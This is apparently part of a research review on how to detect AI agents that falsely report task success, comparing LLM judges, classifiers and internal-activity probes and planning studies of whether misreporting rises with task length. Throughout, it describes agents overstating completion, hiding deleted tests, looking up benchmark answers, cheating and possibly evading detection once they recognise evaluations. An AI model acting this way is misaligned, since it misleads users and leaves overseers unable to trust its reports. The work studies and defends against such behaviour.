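*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that lets a human reviewer start from a claim and work back to the evidence. The tool keeps an unaltered copy of the transcript, and a program converts this into records of messages and tool calls. A model then groups the records into pieces of work, such as a command and its output, and into phases, such as planning or testing. The model also links them by relationships such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". The reviewer can select a claim, follow the links and open the original records.

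In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, and its first tests passed. It then looked at how the library handles missing nodes, added a safeguard and ran another test. The final message reported only one passing run, but the reviewer could see from the links which test covered which behaviour.

This should save a reviewer from reading the log in order, but Kim and colleagues don't measure how much time it saves or how often the links are right. They warn that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A missing link could make a sound claim look unsupported, and a wrong link could make an unsound claim look supported. A reviewer who has to check the links against the original records loses some of the time saved.

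Yang and colleagues did measure accuracy. Their FaithDetector gives GPT-6 Astra a report and the records of the work that came before it. Using the categories from their study of admitted false claims, the model picks out each checkable claim, looks for evidence and labels the claim faithful or unfaithful. It doesn't see the user's later objections or the results of later work.

They compared this with a baseline in which the same model had the same material but only a general request to find unfaithful claims.

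| Result on 2,356 claims | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Faithful claims it left unflagged | 97.76% | 95.83% |
| Flags that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The 12.64-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49, so telling the model what to look for made a real difference.

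These results come from real sessions in which most turns were short, and Yang and colleagues don't break the accuracy down by length or give a cost per report. The method starts from the report's claims, so it can miss omissions. If an agent deletes a test and doesn't mention it, there is no claim to check unless the report says something broader, such as that every test is still in place.

The detector is also more likely to wrongly flag something in a long report, even if it is equally accurate on every claim. It wrongly flags about 2.2% of faithful claims. If these errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 13% of entirely faithful reports with six claims, and in 60% of those with 40. A researcher who counted a report as false after a single flag would therefore find that misreporting appeared to increase with length, even if every report were accurate.

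A checker can avoid rereading the transcript for every claim by working from a summary. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tests this for rules about agents' behaviour. A model writes one account of the run without seeing the rules, and a small model then checks each rule against that account. The small model was at least as accurate using the account as it was rereading the transcript on all eight sets of rules, and significantly more accurate on four. On two of the three benchmarks, the method was cheaper than rereading once there were at least two rules to check.

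The summary-based method worked less well when the evidence was in long file contents, command outputs or the wording of a message. This is a serious limitation for checking reports, because the evidence for a claim about a test or a file is often in those places. If the summary leaves out a failed test, every later check will miss it too.

### Judges that read the transcript

A judge that reads the whole transcript can find problems that nobody thought to write a check for. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) collected 21,730 runs for about $40,000 and used a model to help inspect the logs of four benchmarks. The inspection found that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. It also found a data leak in one agent design, which invalidated that design's results.

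Advani found that judges were much worse at recognising false success. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Advani tested five judge models on tau2-bench conversations using five prompts, and the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.640. Giving three of the models the benchmark's full task specification didn't raise the best score.

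Confident wording swayed the judges. Three of the models gave average failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, to conversations that used the language of completion than to those that used the language of failure. Removing the closing message helped some judges slightly. The models were also fairly old (Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest of the Claude and GPT judges), so newer ones may do better.

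On AppWorld, the judges were given only the agent's calls to the apps, and Advani concluded that the judges treated longer sequences of actions as evidence of success. If so, they would miss more false reports on long runs.

The AppWorld test is only weak evidence that judges can't tell success from failure, because all 200 runs had failed. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task. The agent had recorded "success" in half of the runs and "fail" in the other half. A judge that correctly recognised every run as a failure, with equal confidence, would score 0.5, which is close to the best score of 0.537. The lowest score, 0.274, is more informative, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rate the false successes as more likely to be complete than the admitted failures.

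Giving a judge more of the transcript doesn't always help either. For MCAIR, Xu and colleagues had two judges assess runs by three small open models. Some of the runs had broken tools or missing files. The judges also saw the task and the files involved. The table gives AUROC scores for the judges and for the probe described in the next part.

| Checker | Evidence | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
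|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | final answer | 0.804 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| | answer and last 30% of the run | 0.825 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| | whole run | 0.806 | 0.723 | 0.787 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | final answer | 0.761 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| | answer and last 30% of the run | 0.838 | 0.825 | 0.831 |
| | whole run | 0.844 | 0.806 | 0.838 |
| Probe | the agent's internal activity | 0.923 | 0.909 | 0.934 |

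Judges that saw only the last 30% of a run did about as well as judges that saw all of it, and GPT-4o-mini sometimes did better. Xu and colleagues suggest that early drafts and tool errors distract the judges. Reading only the end would cut the cost of judging by more than two-thirds, but it would be risky on a long job. If an agent deletes a test in the first hour of a three-hour run, the last 30% won't include the deletion.

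Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can judge competently even if it is an unreliable agent, because looking for one specific behaviour is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. Advani's results don't rule this out, because "did the agent complete the task?" is a much broader question than "did any test run after the last edit?" FaithDetector's lead over its baseline also suggests that specific instructions help.

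They recommend that researchers decide what the analysis is for before writing the judge's instructions. The log must also include everything the judge needs, such as the original request. Researchers should then compare the judge's labels with human labels on transcripts they didn't use to refine the instructions. If they are looking for a few catastrophic incidents, they should mainly avoid missing any, since people can check the flagged cases by hand. If they want to know whether misreporting varies with task length, they need to measure false alarms as well as misses.

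### Classifiers and probes

A simpler program can sometimes detect false successes better than an LLM judge. Advani trained classifiers on word counts from tau2-bench conversations, using the benchmark's verdicts to label false and real successes. One classifier scored an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen and took about 1.2 milliseconds per conversation, compared with about 4 seconds for a judge.

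The classifier also worked without the closing message, scoring 0.924 on a random split of the conversations, compared with 0.934 using only that message. Both scores are higher than 0.83 because a random split puts runs of the same tasks in both the training and test sets.

Within a benchmark, a classifier can help choose which runs to review with little computation, but it transfers poorly to new settings. When Advani trained a classifier on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the score fell to about 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples per class from the new setting, the score rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. Nobody has tested whether a classifier trained on short runs works on multi-hour ones, but the drop between two kinds of customer service gives reason to doubt it.

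Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of conversations, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because false successes were much more common in its test set. Based on the share of flags that were correct, they made up about 45% of the judge's test set and about 7% of the classifier's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find only 22% of false successes by flagging 10% of conversations. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still leads by 0.83 to 0.64.

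The AppWorld classifier scored even higher, at 0.95, using only the sequence of app calls. But all of those runs had failed, so it was separating false successes from admitted failures. A user can already tell those apart by reading whether the agent recorded "success" or "fail". The user needs to know which recorded successes are real, and the 0.95 doesn't measure that.

MCAIR uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. The probe combines the activity at the first step, a weighted average of the activity over the two or three steps before the report, and the activity at the report. It scored higher than both judges on all three models.

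Once trained, the probe needs little computation and can run while the agent is working. Xu and colleagues had the agent check its claims against its own record when the probe indicated a high risk. This lowered the rate of unfaithful reports by an average of 40.6 percentage points across two models and three prompts. For Gemma with an ordinary prompt, the rate fell from 57.9% to 19.3%.

These results come from open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't use the method on most leading models, because the companies don't give them access to the internal activity. The probe may also be detecting obstacles rather than dishonest reporting, because every unfaithful report in the training data came from a run with an obstacle, while the faithful ones included successful runs where all the tools worked. A probe that detected only obstacles would still score better than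 chance. The probe might also miss a false claim that the agent believes.

### When judge error looks like an effect of length

Any of these checkers can bias a study of task length if its accuracy differs between short and long runs, as may have happened with Rahman and colleagues' judges.

Two error rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of false reports that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of honest reports that it correctly leaves unflagged. If π is the true share of false reports, the share that the judge flags is

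*p* = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Suppose 3% of reports are false on both short and long tasks, and the judge catches 90% of the false reports in both cases but raises more false alarms on long transcripts.

| Tasks | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3% | 90% | 97% | 5.6% |
| Long | 3% | 90% | 94% | 8.5% |

Misreporting seems to increase by half, even though the agents haven't changed. False alarms have such a large effect because 97% of the reports are honest, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more flags than the false reports do.

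Judge error can also hide a real increase in false success claims. Suppose the true rate doubles from 20% on short tasks to 40% on long ones, while the judge's sensitivity halves from 90% to 45% and its specificity stays at 97%. The measured rate would be 20.4% on short tasks and 19.8% on long ones.

The accuracy of a rate measured with FaithDetector can depend heavily on the true rate. In Yang and colleagues' sample, where about a fifth of claims were unfaithful, it would flag 19.7% of claims, because its misses and false alarms almost cancel out. With the same error rates but a true rate of 3%, it would flag 4.8%, and almost half of those flags would be wrong.

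Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The Rogan–Gladen correction solves the equation above for the true rate:

π = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the long tasks, this gives (0.0852 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.03, or 3%, which is the true rate. A researcher who had measured the judge's accuracy only on short tasks would use a specificity of 97% and get 6.3%, more than twice the true rate. The judge's accuracy therefore needs to be measured separately for short and long tasks.

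How researchers choose reports for human review also affects the measured specificity. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced set from each class. If that means equal numbers of flagged and unflagged reports, flagged reports will make up a much larger share of the set than of the full data. In the long-task example, the raw counts would give a specificity of about 59% instead of 94%. Researchers can correct this by weighting the two groups to match their shares of all reports.

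When false reports are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity also changes the corrected rate a lot. If the true specificity is 94% but the researcher estimates 96%, the corrected rate is 5.3% instead of 3%. To estimate specificity accurately on long runs, people have to check long runs themselves, and at the reading speed assumed earlier, each 89-minute run would take about four hours.

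## What study would measure the effect of length?

To find out whether length itself makes agents misreport, researchers would have to give agents short and long versions of the same work, with lengths fixed before any agent starts. Sorting finished runs into short and long ones doesn't work, because failing makes a run longer. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a standard agent solved 39 of 46 software issues (84.8%) in its shorter runs and 34 of 98 (34.7%) in its longer ones.

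*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* avoids this by defining length as the fewest actions that would complete the task. Finding and buying headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, however many extra actions an agent takes. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) similarly measured the length of 120 tasks by the best available reference solution. The average success rate of eight models fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest to the longest tasks of the same type. The longer tasks could also differ in other ways, so this drop doesn't show that length causes failure.

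### Making a job longer without changing its content

The simplest method is to chain equivalent subtasks. Researchers could draw 4, 8 or 32 bug fixes at random from one pool, so that the average fix is equally hard in every chain. This would show whether agents keep track of what they did, but not how they report on work where each step depends on the last, and METR wouldn't call 32 independent fixes a long task.

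In a second set of chains, each fix could build on the one before. Comparing the two sets would show how much inherited mistakes contribute. But dependent steps may also be harder, so researchers would need to check that people find the individual steps equally difficult in both sets. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) used simple repeated steps to study long execution, and warns that improving on them is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

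The folders that agents review in OverclaimBench differ in subject as well as size, so its results can't isolate the effect of size. Researchers could isolate it by giving agents nested sets of 30, 60, 120 and 240 proofs from the same collection, with the same defective proofs in every set. Agents would probably find the defects more easily in the small sets, so the main measure should be whether the agent accurately reports which files it opened.

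Researchers can also plant the same failure early or late in a run:

| Job | Where the failure occurs | Work left before the report |
|---|---|---|
| 4 parts | part 3 | 1 part |
| 32 parts | part 31 | 1 part |
| 32 parts | part 3 | 29 parts |

The middle and last rows have the same total length, so if agents misreport more in the last row, the cause is the work done since the failure. If they misreport more in the middle row than in the top one, total length matters even when the failure is recent. The agent must not be able to repair the planted failure, because otherwise it would have more time to fix an early failure than a late one.

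Early failures are the more realistic case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs and found that the first fault typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run ended, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures are approximate because a language model did the tracing, but they are a good reason to record whether the agent noticed the failure as well as what it reported.

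### Feasible and obstructed tasks

Obstructed tasks can't be fully completed, so both weak and strong models fail them. But OpenAI has trained models to admit that a task is impossible, and an agent that does so may still hide that it stopped halfway through a feasible one. A study therefore needs both kinds of task, as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) also recommends.

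The two kinds of task should come in matched pairs. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) makes such pairs by running several agents on a solvable task, finding the tools that every successful run used, and removing those tools. This takes little work, but a new model might find a route that none of the earlier agents tried, and the study would then count its true report of success as false.

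*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, has stricter rules. It labels each task feasible or blocked before testing any agent, and an agent's failure doesn't change that label. A feasible task needs a demonstrated solution that the rules permit. A blocked task needs a written explanation of the constraint and a demonstrated way to stop without doing harm. However, *V³AST-Bench* discards a pair of feasible and blocked versions if the agent fails the feasible one. A study of misreporting should keep those pairs, because they contain the ordinary failures it needs.

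Removing a tool can also change what a report means. In an experiment in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), models falsely reported completion in 6.2% of responses. When the researchers withdrew tools and assigned responsibility for the remaining work to someone else, the rate rose to 64.4%. The models may have meant that they had nothing left to do, not that the user's task was finished. An obstructed version should therefore leave the agent responsible for the same work and require it to state in its report whether the user's task is finished.

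### Recording success, misreporting and severity

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) analyses benchmark scores in two parts: whether a run succeeds, and how well it scores if it does. A study of agents' reports could similarly use three parts: whether the run failed, whether the report hid the failure, and how serious the false report was.

The study would need to measure the share of failed runs that a model reports as successes, not just false reports per run. A model that fails 40% of its runs and misreports 10% of those failures makes false reports in 4% of runs. So does a successor that fails 20% of its runs and misreports 20% of those failures.

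To measure how severe a false claim is, researchers could adapt the partial-credit score that *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) uses to grade unfinished work. The paper divides each task into three to six parts and weights them by importance. In one bug fix, finding the cause is worth 0.25, the repair 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. If an agent claims to have finished this task but the data is damaged and the tests fail, it has overstated its score by 0.40.

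A graded score helps when an agent falsely claims to have finished a job it has only partly done. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent had to add a dropdown for choosing a domain. It changed one form and the server code, got the project to build, and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the page still used plain text boxes. The score measures only missing work, though. A skipped security check might count for little in the score but do great damage, so reviewers should also rate the likely harm, without knowing whether the run came from the short or the long group.

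### How many runs

Telling a misreporting rate of 10% from one of 5% takes a lot of failed runs. With an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the number in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

Under the constant-hazard model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon fails about 4% of feasible one-hour tasks, so collecting 430 failures would take around 10,000 runs. Obstructed tasks would need only 430 runs, because every run fails.

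Both figures assume independent runs, and repeats of the same task aren't independent. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. With *k* tasks and *m* repeats of each, the runs are worth

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. OverclaimBench has 5 tasks and 20 repeats per model. If ρ is 0.3, those 100 runs are worth 100/6.7, or about 15. More repeats would barely help, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 5/0.3, or about 17.

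The true ρ may be higher than 0.3. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran models up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, and found values from 0.304 to 0.774. At the upper end, OverclaimBench's 100 runs would give about as much information as six independent runs. These values measure how correct answers cluster, and false reports may cluster more or less.

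The table shows what the 10% versus 5% comparison would require in each group if ρ is 0.3. It counts only failed runs.

| Failed runs per task | Failed runs needed | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 430 |
| 3 | 690 | 230 |
| 6 | 1,080 | 180 |
| 20 | 2,890 | 145 |

Mustahsan and colleagues show that a fixed number of runs is best spread over as many tasks as possible. In their example, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. But their calculation leaves out the work of writing new tasks. When a task takes weeks to write, three or more repeats of each task may be a sensible compromise.

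Clustering reduces precision less if every task appears in both a short and a long version, because differences between tasks then largely cancel out. Precision then depends mainly on how much the effect of length varies from task to task. If the effect were the same for every task, 100 runs per group on five tasks could give a more precise estimate than 100 independent runs per group, but five tasks are too few to show whether it is the same. When researchers resample the data, they should keep all the results from one task together, as *InteractiveWorld* does.

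### The supply of long tasks

Existing suites don't have nearly enough long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a report by The Decoder. METR runs each task six times, which gives 30 runs of those five tasks. If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same task, is 0.3, they provide as much information as 12 independent runs. Some of the runs also succeed, so they can't contain a false success claim. The 31 tasks of at least eight hours would give 186 runs, equivalent to about 74 independent ones.

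METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it must build much longer tasks. A LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, argued that METR had the money and should just add them. A METR employee replied that long tasks are hard to make and that money isn't the only obstacle. METR had tried with MirrorCode, which it built with the research group Epoch AI. The employee said that MirrorCode turned out to be less representative of METR's existing tasks and that models had partly saturated it before it was finished. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update.

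In MirrorCode, an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 solved one task in 14 hours for $251, and METR and Epoch think the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks (Clark, *Import AI 466*, 2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single run of one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600, and that Opus 4.7 had the best solve rate, 56%.

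| Cost of one run | Cost of 430 runs |
|---|---|
| $10.79 (average in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*) | $4,600 |
| $251 (the 14-hour MirrorCode run) | $108,000 |
| $2,600 (the 19-day MirrorCode run) | $1.1 million |

MirrorCode would also be a limited test of honesty. An exact comparison with the original program's output makes failure easy to establish, but also makes the work unusually easy for the agent to check. Epoch AI's leaderboard version has 30 tasks, made up of 15 programs in two languages each, and runs each task three times. A model that succeeded in 56% of the 90 runs would fail about 40, many of them on the same programs.

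For somewhat shorter jobs, Khanal and colleagues built a balanced set of 396 tasks, with 33 in each combination of three kinds of work and four lengths, from under five minutes to over two hours of human time. They ran ten open models three times per task in two harnesses, and completed 23,392 runs. Between the shortest and longest groups, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Any effect of length on agents' reports might differ as much between kinds of work, so a study that used only software could mislead.

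Their harness logs every run in full, so checking the agents' final messages for false success claims would be an easy first step. This wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because the short and long software tasks also differ in kind. The short ones are single bug fixes, and the longest include moving a program from Python 2 to Python 3.

### Reviewing a sample of the runs

People can't read every transcript, so researchers could sample in two stages. A program and an LLM judge would check every run. People would then review all the flagged runs in full, along with a random sample of the unflagged ones.

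Suppose that 1,000 runs have failed and the cheap checks flag 100 of their reports. Reviewers find that 60 of the 100 are misleading. They also read a random 90 of the 900 unflagged reports and find three more. Each unflagged report they read stands for ten, so the estimated total is

60 + 3 × 10 = 90,

or 9% of failures. Without the weights, 63 misleading reports out of 190 would give 33%. Counting only the confirmed flags would give 6%.

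At four hours per transcript, 190 reviews take 760 hours instead of 4,000. The estimate is less precise, however, because a third of the estimated total now comes from three cases. The 95% range for the total is about 7% to 14%. Reviewing more unflagged runs would narrow it.

METR already uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible cheating, and then has several people examine the flagged runs, which removes false alarms. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs would also show what the flagging missed. Researchers should sample short and long runs separately, because the flagging may miss more in long transcripts and so hide a real increase in false claims. They should include successful runs too, because an agent can finish the task and still falsely claim to have tested its work.

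### Threats to a comparison between generations

A newer model may give fewer false reports because it is better at recognising evaluations. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and says it could be more worried if future models show far fewer visible problems, because they might have learned to evade detection. Longer runs also give an agent more time to notice that the setting is artificial. Neutral prompts help, and researchers should report, for each task length, how often agents say they suspect a test, though an agent may suspect one without saying so.

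Tests can also leak into training data. Parikh recommends using new scenarios alongside the unchanged ones, while Smyth and colleagues keep their folders and planted defects private. A study that ran for years would need both a private set of tasks that stays the same and new tasks from the same templates. If a newer model improved only on the old tasks, leakage would be a likely explanation.

**Changes to the harness.** Smyth and colleagues cite a bug report that version 2.1.219 of Claude Code included a hidden instruction, for Opus 5 only, not to use subagents unless the user asked. Requiring subagents changed misreporting rates in their experiment, so the effect of such an instruction could be mistaken for a difference between models. The company that serves a model can also affect results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the planted defects through one provider and 42% through another.

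The best way to separate the effects of the model and the harness is to run the old and new models at the same time, each in both harnesses. If the reports improve only because of the new harness, the old model's reports should improve in it too. Researchers should save the prompts, versions and settings. Providers can still change a model without notice, so researchers should also rerun the old model instead of reusing its old scores.

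An agent that runs out of budget may never write a report. Suppose 100 long runs fail, 60 of them end in a report, and 12 of those reports falsely claim success. Leaving out the other 40 runs gives a false-claim rate of 20%. If those 40 agents had reported, the rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 52%. Leaving them out also favours agents that keep working over agents that quit early and claim to be done. The study should set budgets in proportion to the length of the reference solution and report separately the runs that still hit the limit.

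Researchers should keep runs in which the agent cheated, and record separately whether it cheated and whether it told the user. Discarding these runs would remove the long tasks where cheating is most common, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Analysis choices can also create a difference between model generations. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. Publishing the analysis plan before the runs start would at least stop researchers from choosing the method that gives the neatest trend.

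### Results that would match each pattern

The study should keep the tasks, obstacles, instructions, report format, budget rule and checking procedure the same across model generations. It should also estimate each model's horizon from the study's own feasible tasks, because published estimates for the newest models are too uncertain.

In the earlier invented example, the new model had a 16-hour horizon and the old one had a 4-hour horizon. Each cell below gives the new model's misreporting rate on failed tasks, then the old model's.

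| Comparison | Falls at every length | Falls only on short tasks | Depends on length relative to the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on 1-hour tasks | 2.5% and 10% | 2.5% and 10% | 5% and 10% |
| Both on 16-hour tasks | 10% and 40% | 40% and 40% | 20% and 40% |
| New on 16-hour tasks, old on 4-hour tasks | 10% and 20% | 40% and 20% | 20% and 20% |

The bottom row, which compares the models at their own horizons, distinguishes the patterns best. Each model also fails half its runs at its horizon, so feasible tasks produce failures at the same rate for both.

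This comparison needs fewer runs than the earlier one because the differences are larger. Distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 10% takes about 200 independent failures per model. With three failed runs per task and a ρ of 0.3, the requirement rises to about 315 failures on 105 tasks, which takes about 630 runs per model. At $251 a run, each model would cost about $158,000. If the two rates were equal, the 95% range for the difference would be about 8 points either way, just narrow enough to rule out the 10-point drop in the first pattern.

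Writing the tasks would be harder than paying for the runs. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* kept 46 of its 120 candidate tasks. At that rate, getting 105 usable tasks for each length would require writing about 275 candidates.

The real rates might not match any column. For example, the new model might misreport more of its failures at every length. The most likely innocent explanation would be that its remaining failures are harder to detect. The planted failures would test this, because they would be the same for both models. If the new model reported those as often as the old one did, its reporting wouldn't have become less honest, at least about failures that both models can detect.
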